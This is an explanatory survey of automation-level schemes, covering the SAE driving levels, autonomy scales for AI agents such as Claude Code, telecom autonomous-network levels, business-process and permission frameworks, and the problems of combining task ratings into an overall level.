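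Jamieson and Skraaning also suspected that the concepts themselves were at fault and that more facts would therefore not help. Kaber had said that levels modelling was in its infancy and that critics should not discard the whole approach because of its faults. Jamieson and Skraaning, counting from Fitts's list, replied that the infancy had lasted 65 years. Their own nuclear studies had given them reason to doubt the predictions, but the results for professionals are too few and too mixed to rule out a pattern. An engineer who knows only a system's level of automation can reasonably treat it as a reason to test how people take over, but not as a forecast of how well they will do.

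The responses differed less about design. Most authors thought that levels alone could not guide it, but they proposed different additions. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley says that designers have to choose which functions to automate and when the automation should operate, as well as its level. Her full model also includes the display that shows people what the automation is doing.

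In Kaber's summary, Neelam Naikar objected that levels record who does a task, whereas designers need to know who could do it if circumstances changed. Suppose a computer normally sends instructions to aircraft, but a controller could send them by radio. If both the computer and the radio failed, the work would stop unless a neighbouring centre could take over, yet the level would be the same whether or not that backup existed. Mary Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. John Lee thought researchers should study networks of people and machines. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* explains his reason: the usual question of "who does what" confines attention to one person and one automated system, such as a driver and a car.

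Jamieson and Skraaning had encountered this limitation when they helped to plan the control of highly automated nuclear plants. The designers had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Research on levels offered no useful guidance on either question.

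Engineers automating oil drilling were just as disappointed. A technical group had discussed the 1978 scale and Endsley and Kaber's scale over five or six meetings. At a workshop in 2014, the group's speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This was an informal poll within one industry, but the people polled were designers, whom the levels were supposed to help.

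Kaber's later position is close in practice to that of Sheridan, who doubted that any science could settle how to divide the work. In Kaber's 2019 scheme, designers use levels at the start to list possible ways of dividing the work and roughly guess their effects. They then turn to methods such as interdependence analysis, test prototypes, and keep observing how people use the system after it goes into service.

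## Levels for vehicles and AI agents, 2014 to 2026

The car industry adopted levels while researchers were arguing over whether they were useful. SAE International, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, issued six levels of driving automation in January 2014 as J3016. Several groups have since adapted these levels for AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings.

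The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In August 2023, work began on a successor to the equivalent international document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

### The driving task, the fallback and the conditions

The ten-level scale ranks the automation of a single decision, whereas J3016 covers a continuous activity, the "dynamic driving task". The task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so the driving levels, like the ten levels, do not cover who sets the goal.

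Someone also has to act if the system fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. This duty is called the fallback, and whoever has it must either keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder. The conditions the system can handle are called its "operational design domain", which may specify types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and geographical areas.

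| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | Person, when needed | Limited |
| 4. High | System | System | System | Limited |
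| 5. Full | System | System | System | Wherever a skilled driver could reasonably drive |

The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver has to watch the road the whole time, even though the car steers itself. At level 3 the person may look away but has to take over when the system signals. At level 4 the system can stop the car safely without help, so the person may sleep.

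The driving levels and the ten-level scale rate automatic emergency braking very differently. The system brakes without the driver's approval, which would put the braking decision at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale. SAE International classifies the system as level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job.

### A level belongs to a feature, not a car

One car can have features at several levels. On a single journey, its driver might use adaptive cruise control to keep a distance from the car ahead (level 1), then a motorway feature that also steers (level 2). In a traffic jam, another feature might take over the whole driving task (level 3). At the car park, the driver might get out and let the car find a space by itself (level 4). With every feature switched off, the car is at level 0. The label "level 4 car" would be accurate only while the car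 is parking itself. The exception is a vehicle built only for driverless operation, where the feature and the vehicle have in effect the same level.

A level also means little without the conditions in which the feature operates. Driverless airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on enclosed tracks with no obstacles. A level 3 feature that works in mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far better technology. SAE International admits that it combined the division of work and the operating conditions into one set of levels for simplicity, although the two are independent. It therefore wants people to state both when they describe a feature.

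For similar reasons, it calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", which would make them names without any ranking. This goes too far, because the levels clearly rank how much of the driving the system does, even though they do not rank technology or safety. Each step up to level 4 gives the system another duty, and level 5 removes the limits on where it can perform those duties.

### Levels assign duties

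The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the user, so no set of tests can establish the level. A person who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature still has the duty to take over. Likewise, a level 4 feature on a prototype stays at level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it.

A level therefore describes who is supposed to do what, which may differ from what happens in practice. This matters most at level 3, where the person is in the position Bainbridge described, idle until something goes wrong. The standard makes the person responsible for taking over when the system requests it, but cannot ensure that they are ready. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At 95 km/h, a car covers about 130 metres in five seconds, and in that time someone who has been watching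 a film has to work out what is happening.

SAE describes these duties as technical, not legal, so each country's law determines who pays after a crash. In practice, legal liability is closely connected to these duties. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the manufacturer is liable when a feature at level 3 or above is driving, while the driver remains responsible at level 2.

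This difference affects what companies sell. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both launched level 3 systems, which cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes to make a similar change. Both companies are putting more effort into "level 2+", the industry's term for systems that may steer hands-free and change lanes by themselves while the driver keeps watching.

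Level 2+ is not an official level. The chair of the J3016 committee told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there are no levels in between, because the person in the driver's seat either has to supervise or does not. This strict division makes the duties clear, but it also means that a level 2 feature can work on more roads and at higher speeds than a level 3 one. The level reflects what the manufacturer is willing to answer for, not necessarily how capable the machine is.

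### Levels for AI agents

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind scheme for rating progress towards artificial general intelligence, included an early scale of AI autonomy. It rated autonomy separately from performance and generality, with levels running from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that works by itself. Morris and colleagues thought that better capabilities would make higher levels of autonomy possible. Only the top level was called an agent, so the scale is of limited use now that people supervise some agents closely and leave others alone.

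In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To show that the level is a choice, they imagine an agent with the same model and tools at every level, helping a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

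| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share | Edits the plan, does some of the work and can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore | Gives advice and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
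| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or a consequential choice | Supplies passwords and accepts or rejects proposals |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and finds ways around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

On this view, more autonomy is not always better. A person who wants to learn to analyse data may prefer level 1, however capable the agent is. Level 5 may be justified when the user would only introduce errors, or when the agent works in a closed environment and its mistakes cannot cause harm outside it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale for agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels.

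A low level does not guarantee close human control, because Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the initial request as the user, and this may be another AI agent. An agent at level 1 does only what its user directs, but if that user is an agent at level 5, no person directs either of them. To find out how much control people have, one would have to follow the chain of requests back to a human.

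### Autonomy as one of several properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, stayed closer to the driving standard. They adapted its six levels into a scale from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2 the agent can do a range of tasks, but the principal has to stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything alone in certain circumstances.

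The adaptation lost some of the standard's precision. SAE lists the parts of driving, so "the entire driving task" has a definite meaning. No such list exists for a general-purpose agent, so it is unclear what "all tasks" covers at A.5. The fallback also changed: a level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop when it leaves its conditions, whereas at A.4 the principal provides oversight outside the agreed circumstances. In this respect A.4 is closer to level 3 of the driving standard.

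More usefully, the proposal treats autonomy as only one of four properties, alongside efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality (how widely the agent can be applied). Efficacy matters because a financial agent that executes trades worth millions needs more oversight than one that only recommends trades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy from E.0 to E.5 by combining an agent's power over its environment with the kind of environment. An agent with little power in the physical world gets E.3, the same as one with complete control of a simulation.

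They offer this as rough guidance, and its three types of environment do not cover every case. An environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the world only through people. An agent that deletes a company's customer records fits none of these, since the records are real but not physical and the agent can delete them without a person's help. Still, the four ratings together form a profile, like the four levels of the 2000 model, and can distinguish two agents that have the same autonomy but could do very different amounts of harm.

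Other scales that borrowed from SAE changed more of its meaning. *OS-MAP* (2025), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, used a five-level scale to sort 416 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The levels run from carrying out single clicks to anticipating what the user needs and acting without a request. The top level therefore includes choosing goals, which SAE deliberately left out of the driving task. None of the 416 tasks tests this top level. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, used six levels inspired by J3016 for agents that manage and analyse data. Level 5 is not equivalent across these schemes.

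### One coding agent on three scales

The scales can give very different ratings to the same system, such as Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. Suppose a developer asks it to fix an online shop that charges tax twice. The agent reads the program, edits a file and runs tests, and repeats these steps until the tests pass. The developer can have it ask before each edit or command, or let it proceed without asking, and can interrupt it either way. The ratings below are judgments, and assume the agent works on the developer's own computer, where a wrong command could destroy files.

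| Scale | What it rates | Agent asks before each action | Agent acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale | One decision, such as whether to run a command | 5 | 7 |
| SAE-style scale (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | How far the agent can work without the principal's control | A.2 | A.2 |
| User-role scale (Feng and colleagues) | The user's part in the whole task | 2 | 4 |

On the ten-level scale, an agent's level depends on whether the developer must approve each action. An agent that prompts for approval before running a command is at level 5, while one that runs the command without prompting and then shows what it did is at level 7.

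The SAE-style rating is the same with approval prompts on or off, because the developer has to be ready to step in either way. With the prompts off, the developer can no longer approve commands before they run but still has to notice when the agent is doing damage. The driver of a level 2 car likewise has to watch the road even with both hands off the wheel.

On the user-role scale, a developer who approves each of an agent's actions and can rewrite any file is closer to a collaborator than to an approver, which is level 4. By the scale's definition, an agent that has to consult its user before each action has little autonomy, and an approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Without the approval prompts, the agent plans and works alone until it needs help, and the developer becomes an approver. Feng and colleagues assigned level 4 in 2025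 to Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition.

Changing the conditions has a different effect. If the agent works without prompts on a sealed-off copy of the shop's program and only has to propose a fix, the worst it can do is spoil the copy, so the developer does not need to watch it. The SAE-style rating rises to A.4, while the other two ratings stay at 7 and 4. No formula can therefore convert one scale into another, and calling an agent "level 4" is meaningless without naming the scale, the task and the conditions.

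### Capability, permission and use

People also use "level of autonomy" to mean what an agent can do, what it is permitted to do, or what its users let it do in practice. Claude Code might be able to fix the tax error and update the live shop unaided. The shop's owner might permit it to change only a test copy. A developer might approve every edit to that copy, although the owner does not require this.

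Cars show the same differences. S&P Global reports that United Nations rules now permit level 3 motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, but only in countries that have adopted the rules into national law. Mercedes's system reached 95 km/h in Germany. Few customers wanted such systems, so how much driving the systems did could not be inferred from the legal limit or the car's top automated speed.

Feng and colleagues proposed "autonomy certificates" to regulate how autonomously AI agents may operate. A developer would submit an agent to an independent body, with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level. The body would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, since a new tool, for example, might give the agent new decisions to make.

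Capping an agent's level does not by itself make it safe. In their example, a level 5 agent can earn money unaided, and a level 4 agent can do so after a single approval. The risks are similar if the user approves without looking. They list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem, and it resembles the complacency of operators who monitor a reliable machine.

The proposed test also makes the level depend on capability again. The body would first run the agent on a set of tasks without a user, then allow more and more help until the agent reached a required success rate. The amount of help it needed would determine the level. An agent that never asks for approval could then rate level 5 on easy tasks and level 2 on hard ones, even though its developer had changed nothing. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much involvement its developer designed it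 to require.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of how people used Claude Code. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts. Experienced users seem to have replaced approval beforehand with supervision during the work, a move from level 5 towards level 7 on the ten-level scale.

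Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust or more ambitious tasks contributed as well as model capability. The comparison of new and experienced users is less conclusive, because people who keep using an agent may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The figures also cover only one company's product, and do not show whether the users who interrupted more often were catching the mistakes that mattered.

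## Scales written for operations and whole organisations

Telecom companies were early to apply levels of automation to a company's operations. A large operator runs millions of radio cells and service settings, and its equipment produces more alarms in a day than control room staff can read. To divide this work between people and software, the company has to assign hundreds of tasks, many of which affect each other.

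The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecom standards, approved a six-level scheme in February 2020. The scheme is set out in *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (2020), better known as Y.3173. China's three big mobile operators were among its supporters at the ITU. TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, sets out almost the same scheme under different names in its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024). So does 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, in its *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*.

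| Function (name in Y.3173) | Matching type in the 2000 model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution (action implementation) | Action implementation | Person | Both | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness (data collection) | Information acquisition | Person | Both | Both | System | System | System |
| Analysis (analysis) | Information analysis | Person | Person | Both | Both | System | System |
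| Decision (decision) | Decision selection | Person | Person | Person | Both | System | System |
| Intent (demand mapping) | None | Person | Person | Person | Person | Both | System |

Four of the five functions closely match the four-type model. The fifth, intent handling, translates what an operator or customer wants into detailed instructions and then reports whether the network has delivered it. For example, an operator might ask that video calls in a stadium not drop during a match, and the system would work out which radio settings to change.

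Intent handling comes closer to addressing who sets the goal than the ten levels or the driving levels do, but the telecom bodies give different answers. In 3GPP's *Concepts and background*, the system only translates a goal that somebody else has stated. TM Forum expects machines at level 5 to generate their own goals, and perhaps to decide whether customer experience matters more than carbon emissions. 3GPP also gives human-reviewed decisions the highest authority at every level, so its level 5 differs from level 10 of the ten-level scale, where the computer ignores the person.

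The telecom table is also more rigid than the four-type model, because it automates functions in a fixed order, starting with execution and ending with intent. The arrival manager that Ruscio and colleagues profiled doesn't fit any column, because it calculates the landing sequence automatically while controllers still give every instruction. The National Research Council panel had recommended this kind of arrangement.

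### From answers to a score

With three possible entries for each of five functions, there are 243 combinations, and the table covers six. TM Forum handles the rest with a weighted questionnaire, which works roughly like this:

1. Choose one kind of work in one part of the network, such as dealing with faults in the radio access network, which connects phones to the operator. TM Forum calls this combination a scenario.
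2. Answer multiple-choice questions about who performs each task within the five functions.
3. Weight the answers and combine them into a score, which need not be a whole number.

One sample question is how the system collects data about faults. From best to worst, the possible answers are that it does so automatically, that it follows rules or templates written by people, and that people use the system to collect the data themselves. This question and one about filtering out redundant alarms each have a weight of 5 per cent.

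The weights matter because an overall score may not show which functions are automated. If the five functions counted equally, a system that scored 4 for execution, 4 for awareness, 3 for analysis, 2 for decisions and 1 for intent would get 2.8 overall. A system that scored 2 for intent and 3 for everything else would also get 2.8, but people would make more of the decisions in the first system.

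The questionnaire rates a single scenario rather than a whole network. TM Forum lists 11 kinds of work, from planning to complaint handling, and gives six parts of a network as examples. Pairing each kind of work with each part would make 66 scenarios. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* (2023) was meant to cover "a network, or part of a network", but the following year TM Forum acknowledged that the overall levels operators reported did not allow a true comparison. 3GPP calls a network's overall level a "comprehensive reflection" of the levels of its parts. This description determines the overall level only at level 5, which requires full autonomy everywhere. An operator with half its scenarios at level 2 and half at level 4 could call itself level 2, 3 or 4 by taking the lowest, average or highest level.

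### What operators claimed in 2025 and 2026

At first, operators rated themselves. Two dozen of them tried the questionnaire in 2024, and they averaged 2.8 for fault management in the radio access network and 2.5 in the core network, which routes calls and data. According to TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, doubted that operators would keep rating themselves honestly, and expected every one to rate itself at level 4 by 2025 unless somebody outside reviewed the results.

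In 2025 TM Forum began selling an audit of these self-assessments (TM Forum, *New AN level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4*, 2025). In China, certified experts from CAICT, a government research institute, help carry it out (Weekly Voice, *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation*). The table gives some of the audited results, taken from Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*, Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* and Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026).

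| Operator | Scenario | Level | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC Net, Denmark | Saving energy in the radio access network | 4 | 2025 |
| China Mobile, Henan and Guangdong | Faults in the IP network, which carries data traffic | 4.0 | November 2025 |
| AIS, Thailand | Faults in the radio access network | 3.8 | November 2025 |
| stc, Saudi Arabia | Faults in the IP network | 3.6 | November 2025 |
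| NBN Co, Australia | Maintaining one service on the fixed wireless network | 4.0 | June 2026 |

An audit is better evidence than a company's self-assessment, but the industry wrote the test. AIS and Ericsson took part in the workshops that developed it, and Ericsson later supplied the systems for which TDC Net and NBN Co received level 4.

The NBN Co result shows how narrow a scenario can be. In certain weather the atmosphere bends radio signals, which slows the wireless broadband that NBN Co provides in regional Australia. The company's system predicts the problem, traces its cause, applies a fix and reverses it if necessary. The auditors gave the system the highest answer in all eight areas they examined. Ericsson (2026) announced the result as a validation for a single service, so it gives little information about how NBN Co installs equipment or answers complaints.

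By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, an average of fewer than three each, and some were below level 4. Operators choose what to submit. Bain, a consultancy that works with TM Forum on the assessments, found that the average score of the scenarios tested rose by about 1.1 levels between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7. Part of this rise may come from operators starting with easier work. The average for changing the network's configuration was 1.9. Such changes involve equipment from several suppliers and data from several departments. In a survey reported in *Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024), respondents named integration across parts of the network as a serious difficulty more often than anything else.

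Estimates for whole networks are lower, and they vary. Bain puts most operators at level 1 or 2, while TM Forum puts most between levels 2 and 3. In a TM Forum survey reported by Telecoms Tech News, 21 per cent of respondents placed themselves at level 3 or above overall. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6 per cent reported level 4. There is no fixed rule for combining scenarios into an overall level, so the estimates may vary as much because of how they were combined as because of the networks themselves.

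### What people still do at level 4

At level 4 the system performs four of the five functions in the table by itself, but in TM Forum's designs people still set objectives, replace broken hardware and take over when the system cannot handle a problem. For home broadband complaints, the target is for the system to fix 55 per cent of common faults remotely, so engineers would still have to make many visits.

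People also review high-risk commands in TM Forum's design for fault management. The system runs these commands only after someone approves them, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. The table, however, assigns every decision at telecom level 4 to the system. A network can therefore reach telecom level 4 while people still decide whether to run the riskiest commands.

People are also needed to handle exceptions. NBN Co's system works without intervention "in the standard operational flow", so its rating does not indicate how often exceptions occur or who handles them. According to Telecoms Tech News, TeckNexus, a research firm that follows 50 operators, found that none had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. These reviewers may end up in the position Bainbridge described, seeing only the cases that the machine could not handle.

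Staff may also have more to look after, and a telecom level does not measure this extra work. China Mobile, which rated its whole network at 3.2 in 2023, reported that the average number of sites maintained per person had risen by 20 per cent.

### Business processes and who runs them

Telecom levels still run along one line from manual to autonomous. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) replaces the line with a triangle for business processes in general, meaning chains of activities that produce a result, such as checking and paying a supplier's invoice. The triangle's corners represent work done by people, by rule-based software and by AI agents.

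Rule-based software and agents get separate corners because they fail differently. A rule-based program follows instructions written in advance, and may stop or alert a person when it meets a case the instructions don't cover. An agent can choose an action that nobody specified. A single line would rank an agent as more automated than a program, but a company that wants identical invoices treated identically might prefer the program.

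Dumas and colleagues also separate performing an activity from orchestrating the process, which means deciding what happens next and who does it. Take two imaginary offices that each register an invoice, match it to an order, check it and pay it:

| | Who decides the next step | Who performs the four activities |
|---|---|---|
| First office | A clerk | Rule-based software |
| Second office | Rule-based software | Clerks |

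The triangle places the first office in the human region because its clerk can hold back a suspicious invoice or send it to be checked twice. It places the second in the rule-based region because the clerks there work through whatever the software assigns them. Counting automated activities would instead give the first office four out of four and the second none. The distinction matters more for a process than for a single task such as removing a nut, because a process offers many chances to change its course.

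The triangle is less informative about a single activity than the older scales are. An employee who registers an invoice that a machine has filled in counts as performing the activity manually, as does one who types in every figure. Dumas and colleagues recover some of the detail by describing common arrangements, such as an agent that prepares investment advice for a banker to approve.

The paper gives no formula for placing a process within its region of the triangle. In its example, a detective runs an investigation but delegates database searches to software and the analysis of digital evidence to an agent. Each delegated activity moves the investigation away from the human corner. How far it moves is unclear, since a search that takes a second and an interview that takes a day are both activities. The triangle comes from a position paper based on a talk, and is better suited to comparing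 designs than to measuring them.

### Permission that widens from a task to an organisation

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, set out five levels for deciding how much freedom the oil company should allow its AI systems. The levels also reflect whether a process runs through one department or many.

| Level | What people do | What the AI may do | Scope | What a failure usually means |
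|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Hands on | Call the AI for each task | Carry out that task | Local task | One mistake, which the caller can correct |
| A2. Instructions on | Ask for advice, then decide and act | Recommend | Decision support | Bad advice that misleads someone |
| A3. Eyes on | Supervise | Carry out several steps, if people approve them or can undo or limit the harm | Workflow | An unwanted action |
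| A4. Mind on | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions | Pursue the goal without approval of each step, even if some steps are irreversible | System | A badly designed goal or limit |
| A5. Mind off | Set policies | Make and carry out decisions within them | Organisation | A failure of governance |

As the levels rise, people do their part of the work earlier. At A3, a supervisor can still catch a bad action during the work. At A4, the person has to foresee it when writing the limits, and at A5, when writing the policy.

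To assign a level, reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5. This rating caps the permission, so a system at C3 can receive at most A3. The reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable, and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

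ExxonMobil's two example systems both operate one level below the highest they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but a badly chosen repair might corrupt other data, so a person supervises it at A3. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but may only advise, at A2, because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo.

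The data system also shows that a system can rate higher than any of its parts. Each of its specialised agents is at C3, but together they are at C4, because a supervising agent can turn the request "find and fix data gaps" into a search, a diagnosis and a repair. Averaging the agents' ratings or taking the highest would give only C3, so Zheng and colleagues rate the combined system directly. The engineers' system also has a supervising agent, but that agent mostly passes each question to one specialist, so the whole system stays at C3.

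The permission levels combine freedom with scope, but the two need not rise together. A company might let software delete junk mail unsupervised, which is a narrow task with great freedom. It might also have an agent draft every department's budget and submit each line for approval, which is a broad task with very little freedom. Neither case fits a single row of the table. SAE International had admitted a similar compromise in its driving levels.

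The top of the scale is also untested. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3, and neither example goes above A3. Even an A5 rating would apply to one AI system with authority across an organisation, such as an autonomous supply chain, and the rest of the company might still work by hand.

### Four schemes compared

A five-stage scale that OpenAI reportedly showed its staff in July 2024 went further, ending with AI that can do the work of an organisation. Bloomberg reported the four earlier stages as chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as an educated person, agents that act for a user, and "innovators" that help with invention. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. The scale ranked AI by what it could do, not by how any company divided its work, and the reported version did not specify what kind of organisation the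 AI had to match or how much of that organisation's work it had to do.

| Scheme | Unit of analysis | Dimension | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom levels (ITU, 3GPP, TM Forum) | One kind of work in one part of a network, and sometimes the whole network | How far the system takes over five functions | Weighted questionnaire for one scenario; no fixed formula in 3GPP's framework for a whole network |
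| Process triangle (Dumas and colleagues) | A business process | Whether people, rules or agents orchestrate it and perform its activities | None; delegated activities shift its position by an unspecified amount |
| Permission levels (Zheng and colleagues) | An AI application, including all its agents | Freedom allowed, combined with scope | Reviewers rate the combined application; no rule for several applications |
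| OpenAI's stages | AI technology in general | Capability | None reported |

The word "organisation" means different things in the last two rows. For Zheng and colleagues it is the area over which an AI system has authority, and for OpenAI it was a standard of ability. An AI could meet OpenAI's standard without any company giving it authority, and a company could grant A5 to a system that runs only its supply chain. Neither level measures how much of an existing company's work AI does.

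TM Forum's *Comparing AOMM and Autonomous Network Levels Evaluations* distinguishes the "autonomous operations maturity model", which covers the whole enterprise, from the level questionnaire, which covers particular network scenarios. An operator can therefore have a scenario at level 4 without claiming that the whole company is at that level.

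## Why task levels do not add up to an organisation

A company that wants to state its overall level of automation usually has to combine ratings of single tasks. The telecom bodies have no fixed rule for doing this across a whole network. Choosing a rule is difficult, and even a good one cannot recover facts that nobody recorded when rating the tasks, such as how many decisions each person has to approve and who is responsible for them.

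### Averages, minimums and shares

Two imaginary insurance units each divide claim handling into five tasks, which have these ratings on the ten-level scale.

| Task | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Register the claim | 10 | 8 |
| Check that the policy covers it | 10 | 8 |
| Estimate the loss | 10 | 8 |
| Decide whether to pay | 1 | 9 |
| Send the money or the refusal | 10 | 8 |

Both units average 8.2, but in the first a person decides every claim without help, while in the second the computer decides the claims and whether to tell the staff. A customer with a disputed claim would probably care about this difference most. Which unit is more automated depends on the aggregation rule.

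| Aggregation rule | First unit | Second unit | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean level | 8.2 | 8.2 | Neither |
| Lowest level | 1 | 8 | Second |
| Share of tasks at level 7 or above | 80% | 100% | Second |
| Share of tasks at level 10 | 80% | 0% | First |

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical engineering, defines *degree of automation* as the proportion of a system's functions that are automatic, in a 2013 entry in its online vocabulary, Electropedia. The experiments used the same term for a combination of type and level. The Commission's definition is closer to the score of 8/9 that Clough and colleagues gave a screw machine in 1965. An AI company that reports what share of its code AI wrote is also giving a ratio of this kind.

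Electropedia's related entry *automatic operation* (2013) describes control equipment that performs all its functions without action by a human operator. Levels 7 to 10 fit this description, and level 6 arguably does too if nobody uses the veto. On that reading, the first unit scores 4/5 and counts as semi-automatic, while the second scores 5/5 and is fully automatic. The ratio therefore distinguishes the two units, unlike the mean. But the ratio has only one threshold, so a unit that reports every action to its staff would score the same as one that ignores them.

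An aggregation rule should pass at least two tests. First, the result should not depend on which numbers stand for the levels, because the ten-level scale gives only an order. Renumbering level 10 as 20 keeps the order but raises the first unit's average from 8.2 to 16.2, while the second unit's average stays at 8.2. Renumbering levels 8, 9 and 10 as 18, 19 and 20 also keeps the order, but the first unit then averages 16.2 and the second 18.2. The mean can therefore put either unit ahead, and the two tied at 8.2 only because of the original numbering. The lowest level and the shares pass this test because they use only the order.

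The second test is that the result should not change when someone lists the same work in more detail. If the first unit's manager splits "register the claim" into five smaller tasks, all at level 10, the unit has eight automatic tasks out of nine. Its share rises from 80 to 89 per cent and its mean from 8.2 to 9.0, although nobody has automated anything. The lowest level passes this test too, provided that each smaller task has the same level as the original. But it discards almost all information about the other tasks. A unit that did all five tasks by hand would also score 1, and so would a company with one manual task among thousands.

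Weights can correct the share, because the five small tasks can split the original task's weight between them. Electropedia therefore requires anyone who states a degree of automation to weight the functions and specify the limits of the system. The limits matter because the first unit could reach 100 per cent by moving the person who decides into another department. But the definition does not specify how to choose the weights. If deciding whether to pay counts for half of the work, the first unit's share falls from 80 to 50 per cent.

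Working hours, the obvious choice of weight, change when a task is automated. Once a computer registers claims in a second, nearly all the remaining hours belong to the person who decides them, so weighting by current hours would make the first unit look almost entirely manual. Weighting by the hours from before automation would reflect a division of work that the unit no longer has.

Economists face the same choice when they combine ratings of tasks to estimate how exposed an occupation is to AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) lists several approaches. One group weights tasks by whether they are core or supplemental to the job, another asks the AI model Claude to estimate how long each task takes, and a third uses workers' answers about how often they do each task. A systematic review cited in the paper found that different methods often reach contradictory conclusions, though the methods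 differ in more than how they weight tasks.

Sometimes the weights hardly matter. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) recalculated an older measure of AI exposure and found that equal weights gave almost the same scores for occupations as weights based on each task's importance (correlation 0.986). This is reassuring when comparing hundreds of occupations, but less so for a single unit with five tasks, where one weight can decide the result.

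### Tasks that depend on each other

An average, weighted or not, treats each task as contributing separately to the result. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that this is wrong when tasks are complements, meaning doing one well makes the others more valuable. The title refers to the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose an insurer settles a claim correctly only if all five tasks go right, and each independently goes right 90 per cent of the time. The insurer then settles 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of claims correctly. If computers perform four of the tasks perfectly and a person still does the fifth, the figure rises to 90 per cent, and every remaining error comes from the fifth task. Perfecting that task would have added about 7 percentage points before automation, but would now add 10. Automation has made the person's work more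 valuable, which is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when a company automates part of a job. They conclude that bottlenecks matter more than average exposure to automation, and that measures which add up tasks will overstate how many people AI displaces. These conclusions come from a model, and how well they apply to a real job depends on how strongly its tasks depend on each other.

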